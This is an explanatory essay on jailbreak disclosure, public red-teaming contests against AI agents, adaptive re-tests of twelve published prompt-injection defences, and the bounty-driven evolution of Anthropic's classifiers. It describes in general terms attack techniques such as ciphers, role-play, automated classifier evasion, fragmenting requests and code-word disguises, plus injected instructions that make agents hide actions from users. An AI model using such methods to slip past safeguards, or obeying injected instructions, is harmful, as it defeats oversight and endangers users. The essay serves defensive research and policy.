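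In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, mention in passing that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They do not describe the jailbreaks or say where they came from. Their claim supports the view that jailbreaks are dangerous, but it is not evidence that publishing them made these crimes easier.

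### What threat reports leave out

No case described here links a particular attack to a jailbreak that a researcher had published. This is limited evidence that publication is safe, because Google can only report misuse that it detects, and it is most likely to miss attackers whose jailbreaks work and whose requests look innocent. Spreading requests over many accounts also makes detection harder. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no developer sees the conversation.

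Even when Google has the full conversation, it may not be able to tell where a prompt came from, because an attacker who rewrites a public jailbreak in their own words will seem to have invented it. The failed jailbreaks in January 2025 may also make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because the developer has had time to block well-known prompts. A new prompt might work for several days before anyone notices. Google also has a commercial interest in showing that its safeguards work, although it did report cases where they failed.

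The hardest question is what would have happened without publication. A group that failed with a copied prompt might have given up sooner without one, or it might have gone straight to a lie that worked. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar attackers with and without access to published jailbreaks, and threat reports contain no such comparison.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

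A jailbreak is not much use to a criminal if the answers it produces are wrong. Some jailbreaks make the model read a question in code, play a character or write its answer in a strange format, all of which can distract it from the task. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax. As a share of the model's normal accuracy, it is

$$\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0},$$

where $A_0$ is the model's accuracy without a jailbreak and $A_J$ its accuracy with one. A fall from 80% to 72%, for example, is a loss of 10%. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the jailbreak.

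Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost when jailbroken. They used harmless biology questions so that the models would answer with or without a jailbreak. For each of the 28 jailbreaks, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think. On all five sets of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

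Most of this difference came from jailbreaks that hide the request in a cipher, which weaker models often cannot decode. Jailbreaks that rely on role-play or false instructions are closer to the prompts people shared in 2023, and they reduced accuracy by less than a tenth for every model except Haiku. If such a prompt gets past a strong model's safeguards today, the attacker will probably receive answers almost as good as the model can give.

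Getting past the safeguards is the harder part. Some elaborate ciphers got at least half of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that makes a classifier fail to flag a harmful request, got 92% to 100% of the requests through and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. One run of the search produced 135 pieces of text that work with many different questions. Running the search takes skill and resources, but anyone could paste in the results. Zhu and colleagues described their jailbreaks only briefly and deliberately left out the full text.

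Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on harder tasks. The average loss across all the models was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test of multi-step agent tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% with a selection of the jailbreaks. Jailbroken models may therefore be less reliable at carrying out a whole attack than at answering questions about one. But the study covered only Claude models, and the loss may differ on actually harmful questions. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which will lose even less if the trend continues. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when they assess whether a model is safe.

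### Whether attackers already know

People who publish jailbreaks often reply that attackers already know the techniques, so secrecy mainly keeps defenders from learning them. A good deal of evidence supports this. Amateurs invented and shared hundreds of jailbreaks in 2023 without any help from researchers. State-backed hackers got past Gemini's refusals with simple lies, and Islamic State was reportedly running its own training. Such people would learn nothing new from another article explaining that role-play can fool models. Old techniques also remain useful. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which combinations of simple public techniques produced universal jailbreaks for two of four leading models.

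However, someone can know that a technique exists without having a prompt that works. Even a state-backed group with its own programmers tried copying public jailbreaks before trying anything more original. Criminals pay for services like Xanthorox, which suggests that they value convenience even when the underlying models are available to everyone. Boko Haram's commanders needed laptops, subscriptions and a demonstration. For people like these, a finished prompt they can paste into a chatbot removes most of the work.

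Software can also remove that work. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes how 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, and presents a prototype that generates them automatically. As such tools improve, unskilled attackers will depend less on finding finished prompts online, so withholding any single prompt will achieve less. But someone still has to publish or sell the tool, and releasing one that defeats current safeguards could help more attackers than releasing any single prompt.

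The argument that attackers already know is much stronger for general descriptions of familiar techniques than for new, finished prompts that work on current models. Publishing those prompts could add many new attackers to the publish-or-withhold inequality. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want researchers to be freer to discuss their findings, but they consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it. They think developers can usually fix a problem once they know about it. The danger then depends largely on how long the fix takes and whether it also stops variants. In 2023, jailbreaks that anyone could copy kept working for months, and after OpenAI blocked them, a few wording changes often made them work again.

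## Public contests and the re-testing of published defences

Discovering how shallow OpenAI's 2023 repair was required rewording old jailbreaks, and a small research team can try only so many variants. Since then, organisers have invited hundreds or thousands of people at a time to attack many systems, sometimes for prize money. These contests can test whether a defence holds against people who adapt to it. They also leave a public record that researchers can use to look for later repairs.

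### The DEF CON challenge of 2023

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON 31, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The White House supported the event, and *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) described it as the first public red-teaming of its kind. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to complete as many of 21 randomly ordered challenges as possible. Judges awarded points, and the three best players each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

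The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, record that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and submitted 6,384 of them for grading. The graders accepted 2,702, or 42%. Many of these successes were not jailbreaks. In some challenges players had to extract a hidden credit card number or instructions for spying on someone, but in others they needed only a wrong sum or an imaginary mountain range. Players held 2,350 conversations for the credit card challenge and 1,668 for the wrong sums, but only 191 to find answers that treated minority and majority groups inconsistently, which takes longer to demonstrate. The totals therefore reflect what people chose to try in 50 minutes and are a poor guide to which failures were most dangerous.

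The findings came out slowly. The organisers planned to give researchers a cleaned-up dataset in September 2023, publish a report the following February and release the full data in August 2024, a year after the event. Google's Project Zero, by comparison, gives software vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. The delay made the prompts less useful to attackers, but it also meant outside researchers would be studying old models. OpenAI had already replaced the summer 2023 version of GPT-3.5 by that November.

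Michigan Public (2023) reported that the companies said they would use the contest data to make their systems safer. Whether they did is unclear. The summary of the organisers' report, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), mentions no fixes that followed. The dataset also didn't identify which company's model had produced each answer, so outsiders could not check whether a failure from 2023 persisted in that company's next model. Comparisons would have been difficult even with labels, because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied models with extra filters. A company may well have fixed something privately, but outsiders cannot trace the fix to the contest.

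The report did contain some general lessons. Role-play and requests for stories were among the most successful approaches, and models often agreed with false statements from users who sounded like experts. This tendency to agree can mislead people who aren't trying to attack the model. Neither finding was likely to surprise developers by 2024, since people had been sharing role-play jailbreaks for more than a year.

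Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* that the event's data also became the basis of a bounty programme in 2024, and that such public events teach people how AI models fail. They criticise these events for inviting the public to test only systems that companies have already built, when people might have more influence earlier in development. According to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), the second challenge, at the 2024 convention, moved away from collecting one-off prompts and imitated a realistic model evaluation, but it remained unclear how much such testing could do to make AI safer.

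### Attacks on AI agents

Gray Swan, a company that runs an online arena for attacking AI models, held a more focused contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It organised the contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also runs its own expert tests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios in which an AI agent had tools, a job and explicit rules. For example, a medical assistant could look up patient records but was supposed to show users only their own. Players competed for $171,800 in prizes and won if they made the agent break a specified rule. They did not know which of 22 models they were attacking. Automated graders judged the results, and players could appeal to human experts.

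In the contest that Zou and colleagues describe, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack AI agents. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every scenario it was tested on. Zou and colleagues report a higher average attack success rate, 12.7%, because they divide by user sessions, and a session could include several attempts. Prompt injections hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, while instructions typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7%.

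The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a benchmark and ran them on 19 models. With a single attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most models, including two that had not been in the contest, had failed in nearly all scenarios. These rates are higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model.

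Gray Swan ran another contest with the institute and several AI companies, this time for prompt injections only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Players had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. For example, an assistant that sorted email might mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary. Players succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

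Overall, attackers succeeded in 3.2% of attempts, close to the 3.4% of the earlier contest. The second contest used different scenarios and required concealment, which made success harder, so the similar rates do not show that security stayed the same. Attackers also saw the whole conversation in advance, an advantage they would usually lack in real life. Most models ran without their extended reasoning, which may have weakened some of them.

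Players found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, but found one against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. About the same number of people attacked most of the models, so the gap probably reflects the models themselves. Even a success rate of 0.5%, or one in 200 attempts, would still be a concern for a company whose agent reads thousands of emails a day.

Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest, with no sign of the slowdown that Rescorla had looked for in software. This does not prove that the supply of attacks is endless. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so someone who found a good template could change a few words and score again, and nobody repaired the models during the contest.

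### How far attacks carry over

Attackers could reuse much of what they found. In Dziemian and colleagues' data, the most widespread family of attacks consisted of 63 nearly identical texts, all written by one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers described the template only in general terms because anyone could adapt it.

They also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 transferred best, working 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker open-weight model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Zou and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2025, and had also found that models from one company tended to share weaknesses.

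This makes the choice about disclosure harder. A private report about a strong model may leave most other companies' models open to the same attack, but publication would give attackers an attack that works almost everywhere. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, and gave the British and American government institutes the full set. They publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Even this release carries risk, since nobody can patch downloaded copies of Qwen.

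### Whether better models are safer

Neither contest found a strong link between how capable a model is and how hard it is to attack. Such a link would have made contests matter less. Zou and colleagues compared robustness with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities, but attacks succeeded against them at very different rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more secure. Giving models more time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

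In the 2026 contest, the correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31. With only 13 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Within the Claude family, however, the most capable model was also the hardest to break. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are. This supports red-teaming, since it suggests that deliberate work on security makes a difference.

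There is some evidence that newer models are improving. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues re-ran worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Part of this gap arises because players had written some of the attacks specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these made up at most 369 of the 2,679 attacks. Even if all of them worked again on that model, the attacks written for other models must have succeeded about 36% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro.

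The Gemini 3 Pro result is evidence that protection against known attacks carried over into a later model. Because the researchers replayed a fixed list of attacks, the result cannot show how the model would do against attackers who had spent three weeks working on it. Published defences have often done well on such lists and then failed against attackers who adapted their methods to the defence.

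### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The researchers attacked each defence with automated methods that learnt from failed attempts, and also put many of the defences into a public contest. Most of the success rates rose above 90%.

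Three of the defences change the instructions the model receives. To keep an agent focused on what the user wanted, Spotlighting marks which text to trust and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request. As few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded against these two defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds an optimised warning against jailbreaks, and attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

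Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the new attacks raised it to 96%. StruQ and Circuit Breakers failed in every case the researchers tried. These results conflict with *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that calls training a fundamental and durable way to make a model robust. The effects of training stay with the model wherever it runs, but the results suggest that the model may learn to resist little beyond the attacks in its training data.

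Four defences are filters that look for suspicious text. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The last two defences rely on a secret check. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test to see whether the incoming text has distracted it. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but attackers bypassed it every time. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a different task, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions both times. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

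People did even better than the automated methods. More than 500 competed in the contest for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 combinations of model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Much of a crowd's advantage therefore comes from having many people with different ideas, which a company's own team may lack.

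### Why fixed lists overstate protection

Suppose $s(x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ gets past a defence. A test on a fixed list $L$ measures the average over that list, but a determined attacker looks for the best attack among all the possible ones, $X$:

$$\text{fixed-list rate}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x\in L}s(x)\;\leq\;\max_{x\in X}s(x).$$

A designer can reduce the success rate of listed attacks to zero by blocking everything on the list, without lowering the maximum success rate across all possible attacks. This happens easily when the designer also used the list, or similar attacks, to build the defence. Adaptive tests come closer to that maximum, but they too give only a lower bound, because a better attacker might find something the test missed.

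Fixed lists also become outdated. Nasr and colleagues tested prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks. Its standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, yet adaptive attacks on the same unprotected model succeeded 75% of the time. Any defence would therefore have scored a perfect 0% on GPT-5 Mini with the standard attack, even if it did nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to attack, which makes the effect of each defence more visible:

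| Defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries when successful | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
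| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard and MELON both look perfect against the standard attack. Under adaptive attack, PIGuard still does better than the other defences, but it cuts the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes from 74% to 39%. It also raises the typical number of tries an attack takes from 13 to 46. This makes attacks meaningfully harder, but an automated attacker can make 46 tries very easily.

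The case against these defences is weaker if the aim is to slow attackers down. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether each defence could fail, rather than how much effort it took. In one contest scenario, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. Players still got past MELON 69 times in all, so it counts as broken, but someone with little skill or patience might have given up. The researchers say filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

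The contest figures for single scenarios are noisy, however. Players succeeded more often with several of the other defences than without them. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, PromptGuard appeared to raise the success rate from 9.3% to 23.8%. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because players had learnt more by the time they reached the second. The filter itself is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

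The re-test did not cover the layered safeguards around a leading chatbot, such as the classifiers Anthropic has opened to public attack. It also left out agents that decide on all their actions before reading any untrusted material. A hidden instruction cannot change a plan the agent has already made, so most of the attacks in the test would have been certain to fail against such agents. This defence should hold against new wordings as well as old ones, because it does not depend on recognising an attack. But it only suits jobs that can be planned in advance, which rules out those where the agent has to read an email before it can decide what to do. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from their decisions, since training alone left every model in their contest vulnerable.

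### The charge of security theatre

Breaking a defence does not by itself make anyone safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) ask in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether red-teaming has become "security theater", a display that reassures regulators without solving the problem. They surveyed the research literature and examined six exercises, including DEF CON 31 and the testing of GPT-4 and early versions of Claude.

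Feffer and colleagues found that the aims of the red-teaming exercises were often vague. An organiser might ask testers to look for "harmful" behaviour, hoping to turn up varied problems, but testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easy to produce and left harder risks unexamined. There was also no common standard for reporting. Only three of the six exercises published any examples of harmful behaviour, and just one released its full set of 38,961 attacks. Organisers differed in what they did with the results, and common definitions of red-teaming, including the one in a 2023 US executive order, did not cover how to document or manage the risks it found. Feffer and colleagues relied on public information and accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but they object to treating the mere fact that it took place as proof of safety.

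This criticism closely fits DEF CON 31, which mixed arithmetic errors with attempts to obtain dangerous instructions, gave people less than an hour, and left no public record of a repair. Part of it does not apply to the later contests, which specified in advance which action counted as a failure, ran for weeks, and sent attacks to companies that could act on them. Supporters can also point out that contests produce training data, shared benchmarks and corrected claims about defences, all of which outlast the contest itself.

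The value of the training data depends on how developers use it. Nasr and colleagues warn that training on a fixed collection of attacks does not generalise well. In earlier research on image recognition, the approach that worked was to keep generating new attacks against the model during training. Developers could use contest data to teach an automated attacker to invent new attacks, which would be more promising than adding old prompts to a blocklist. But neither Zou and colleagues nor Dziemian and colleagues measured how much any model improved after its developer received their data.

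Benchmarks let people compare models on the same attacks, which the unlabelled DEF CON data did not allow. They need regular replacement because developers can train on them, and every model soon looks safe against an old list. Gray Swan planned to refresh the 2025 benchmark through further contests, and Dziemian and colleagues aim to update theirs every quarter. Gray Swan also planned to keep the 2025 benchmark private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for the exact test but requires outsiders to trust the organisers' results. Xu and colleagues add that a single attack success rate doesn't show whether an attack works reliably or transfers to other models, and that ranking attacks and defences on several measures often changes the conclusion.

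Corrections are the easiest of the three benefits to trace. Before October 2025, a company choosing a defence could have read that MetaSecAlign let through 2% of attacks. Afterwards, it could see that a determined attacker would succeed almost every time, and could avoid giving an agent protected by it access to the company's bank account. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could misuse their methods, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous because people would keep relying on defences that do not work. Their argument is strongest for defences that few people have installed, because publication exposes few systems and may stop many others from depending on a weak defence. For a filter that already protects many users, publication could do more harm until those users have something better.

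A correction doesn't make a system less vulnerable unless somebody acts on it. Feffer and colleagues therefore list questions for organisers to answer after each exercise, including who is in charge of the repairs, how anyone will check that they work and what accountability mechanisms exist. Contest organisers could do some of this by inviting the same attackers to try each company's next model and publishing the new results beside the old ones.

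## Anthropic's classifiers under bounty and public testing

Since 2024, Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack successive versions of the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has changed the system in response and published many of the results. This is a rare chance to follow one defence as it was repeatedly attacked and repaired, though it was not a controlled experiment because the attackers and questions changed over time.

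### Rules, examples and training

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes the method. The "constitution" is the set of written rules from which Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples. It covers permitted topics as well as forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden topics tends to block anything that resembles them.

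A model without refusal training then writes questions on all these topics, with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also describe known techniques to a model and have it invent new attacks, so other people's published jailbreaks become training material.

The team trains two classifiers on these examples and a large set of harmless questions. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and also learns to block requests for answers in code, which could hide harmful content from the output classifier.

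The output classifier reads Claude's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off at the first token $t$ where

$$p_t > \theta.$$

Anthropic chooses the threshold $\theta$. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers.

### The first bounty

Anthropic launched a bounty on these safeguards in August 2024. At the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot answers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated over two months. Each could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten dangerous questions. They knew how the system worked,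 and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed.

An answer passed if it contained at least half as much key information as an unguarded model would give. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model, no report passed on more than five. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

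Some of the partial successes were weaker than they looked. Many of the best reports exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by eliciting very long answers, which scored more points. One apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the response. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this error.

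The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that covered only chemical weapons, using smaller classifiers trained on many more examples of permitted content. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and required 23.7% more computation. Some of the test attacks used techniques absent from the training data, but the tests still drew on a fixed list of attacks.

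### The public challenge

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one at a time. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did so in the last two. On 9 February Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder. Four days later Anthropic announced that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It judged another entrant's jailbreak borderline because the entrant had to supply parts of an answer. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

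Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours for these attacks, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they still spent at least three more hours on the eighth. In total, the successful answers to the eight questions contained about 69% as many of the key details as an unguarded model's answers. However, participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, so they might have obtained more detail by continuing.

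Attackers probably succeeded in the challenge after failing in the bounty partly because they got much more feedback. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and on the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Bounty participants usually got one retry. Someone trying to make a weapon would have neither kind of help and would have to test the instructions in a laboratory.

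The bounty's prototype was also exceptionally strict, which left attackers few harmless-looking ways to ask a question. They got an answer to the hardest question in only four reports and to the easiest in more than 30, so a different set of questions can make the same classifier look much stronger or weaker.

Luck could also explain part of the difference. Suppose the two systems were equally hard to beat and people found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The probability of finding none in 4,720 hours would be

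$$e^{-4720/3700}\approx 28\%.$$

The bounty result was therefore compatible with a system that a slightly luckier group would have beaten.

The challenge was in one respect easier than attacking a live service, because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered the classifiers and retrain them when someone got past them.

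### From a report to a repair

A developer that blocks only the reported prompt, as OpenAI did in its 2023 repair, leaves variants of that prompt open. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a way to block both. They gave the defence one successful example from each of six known families of jailbreak. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per family to write imitations in the same style but with different harmful requests. The researchers retrained an input classifier on these imitations and on harmless questions.

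They then tested new attacks of the same kind, and variants that the classifier had not been trained on, such as attacks that hid a request in a different code from the original. Averaged over three models, including GPT-4o, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for the same kind of attack and by 93.6% for the variants.

Much of the improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks of both kinds together still succeeded 12% of the time. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Filters that searched for patterns in the text also stopped most of the original attacks but were much less effective against variants. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless questions than before, though the test may understate the increase a little because its questions came from the same collection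 as the training questions.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty. It generated imitations of attacks from the earlier half of the data, retrained a classifier on them and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is stronger evidence than the results on the six standard families, because the later attacks came from people trying to win money. But those people were attacking the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know about the method may find ways around it.

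The repair also made the classifier worse at recognising harmless biology. On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. Without such a correction, repeated repairs could make the model steadily less useful to biologists, even if most users never noticed.

Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The developer also has to learn about the jailbreak first, and Peng and colleagues warn that even a fast repair doesn't help if a single answer can cause serious harm.

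Anthropic expected anyone building a weapon with Claude's help to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, which would leave time to fix jailbreaks as they appeared. It predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on 10–20% of days, or fewer. Even at 10%, someone who checked every day for three months would find a working one on about nine days. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on those days being too scattered, or the answers too poor, for that person to finish the weapon.

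### How attacks changed the design

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025, on Claude Opus 4. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), they initially covered only biological weapons. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a bounty round just before the launch that offered up to $25,000 and led into a continuing bounty on the deployed system.

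Government red-teamers from Britain and the United States also attacked several versions of the classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes some of their findings. A false claim that a human had reviewed the material got it past an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful conversation. Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough to fix this and changed the structure of its safeguards.

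*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited the use of separate classifiers for input and output. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through innocent material and had Claude reassemble it. Others had Claude disguise its answer, for instance by using the names of foods for chemicals. Each classifier read only its own side of the exchange, so the output classifier checked disguised answers without the question that explained the disguise. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question.

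The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so they looked for a cheaper way to use it. In the final design, a small classifier called a probe checks every conversation, using numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. If $\psi_t$ is the list of these numbers at token $t$, the probe calculates a score

$$z_{\text{probe}}=w^\top\psi_t+b,$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A higher score means the conversation looks more dangerous. The calculation costs almost nothing because Claude has done most of the work. When the score is high enough, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger exchange classifier also examines the conversation. The final score is $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$. The probe can afford to be oversuspicious because its alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal. The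 two also tend to make different mistakes, so the combination catches attacks that either would miss.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the classifiers. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
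|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers found eight flaws in 993,000 attempts on the three newer versions combined, and 13 in 695,000 on the old one. If all four versions were equally secure and every attempt were independent, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer versions would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because one person may send thousands of related attempts. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds.

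Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Attackers had found four that answered every question on the old version. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.1, with roughly a one-in-three chance of producing none. The result is encouraging but does not by itself prove that universal jailbreaks became rarer. Bounty participants also found none on the third version, but experts outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

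The reductions in computation and refusals are much clearer. Anthropic reports that the final version adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% in the 2025 paper, and that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Part of the drop in refusals came before the redesign, since the old structure refused only 0.073% of traffic by the time Cunningham and colleagues compared it with the new ones.

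Zhu and colleagues later also got past deployed classifiers with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026.

### How much of the improvement lasts

Anthropic has good evidence that it can keep old attacks blocked. Before launching Claude Opus 4, it re-ran successful attacks from the first bounty, and the new classifiers stopped 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing.

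Retraining on imitations of known jailbreaks stopped most variants in experiments, but people kept finding others. Replacing dangerous words with innocent ones was among the most successful strategies in the February 2025 challenge, and the same idea still worked when Cunningham and colleagues tested classifiers that read questions and answers separately. Reading them together should be more durable than learning particular disguises, because many disguises relied on the classifier not seeing both. Some disguises still worked, though, and attackers found flaws in all three newer versions.

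The protection has carried over to later models fairly well, since Anthropic can reuse the written rules, training examples and collected attacks. Anthropic has put successive classifiers on models from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and it added another for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The probe is less portable. It uses one model's internal activations, so Anthropic has to train a new probe for each model.

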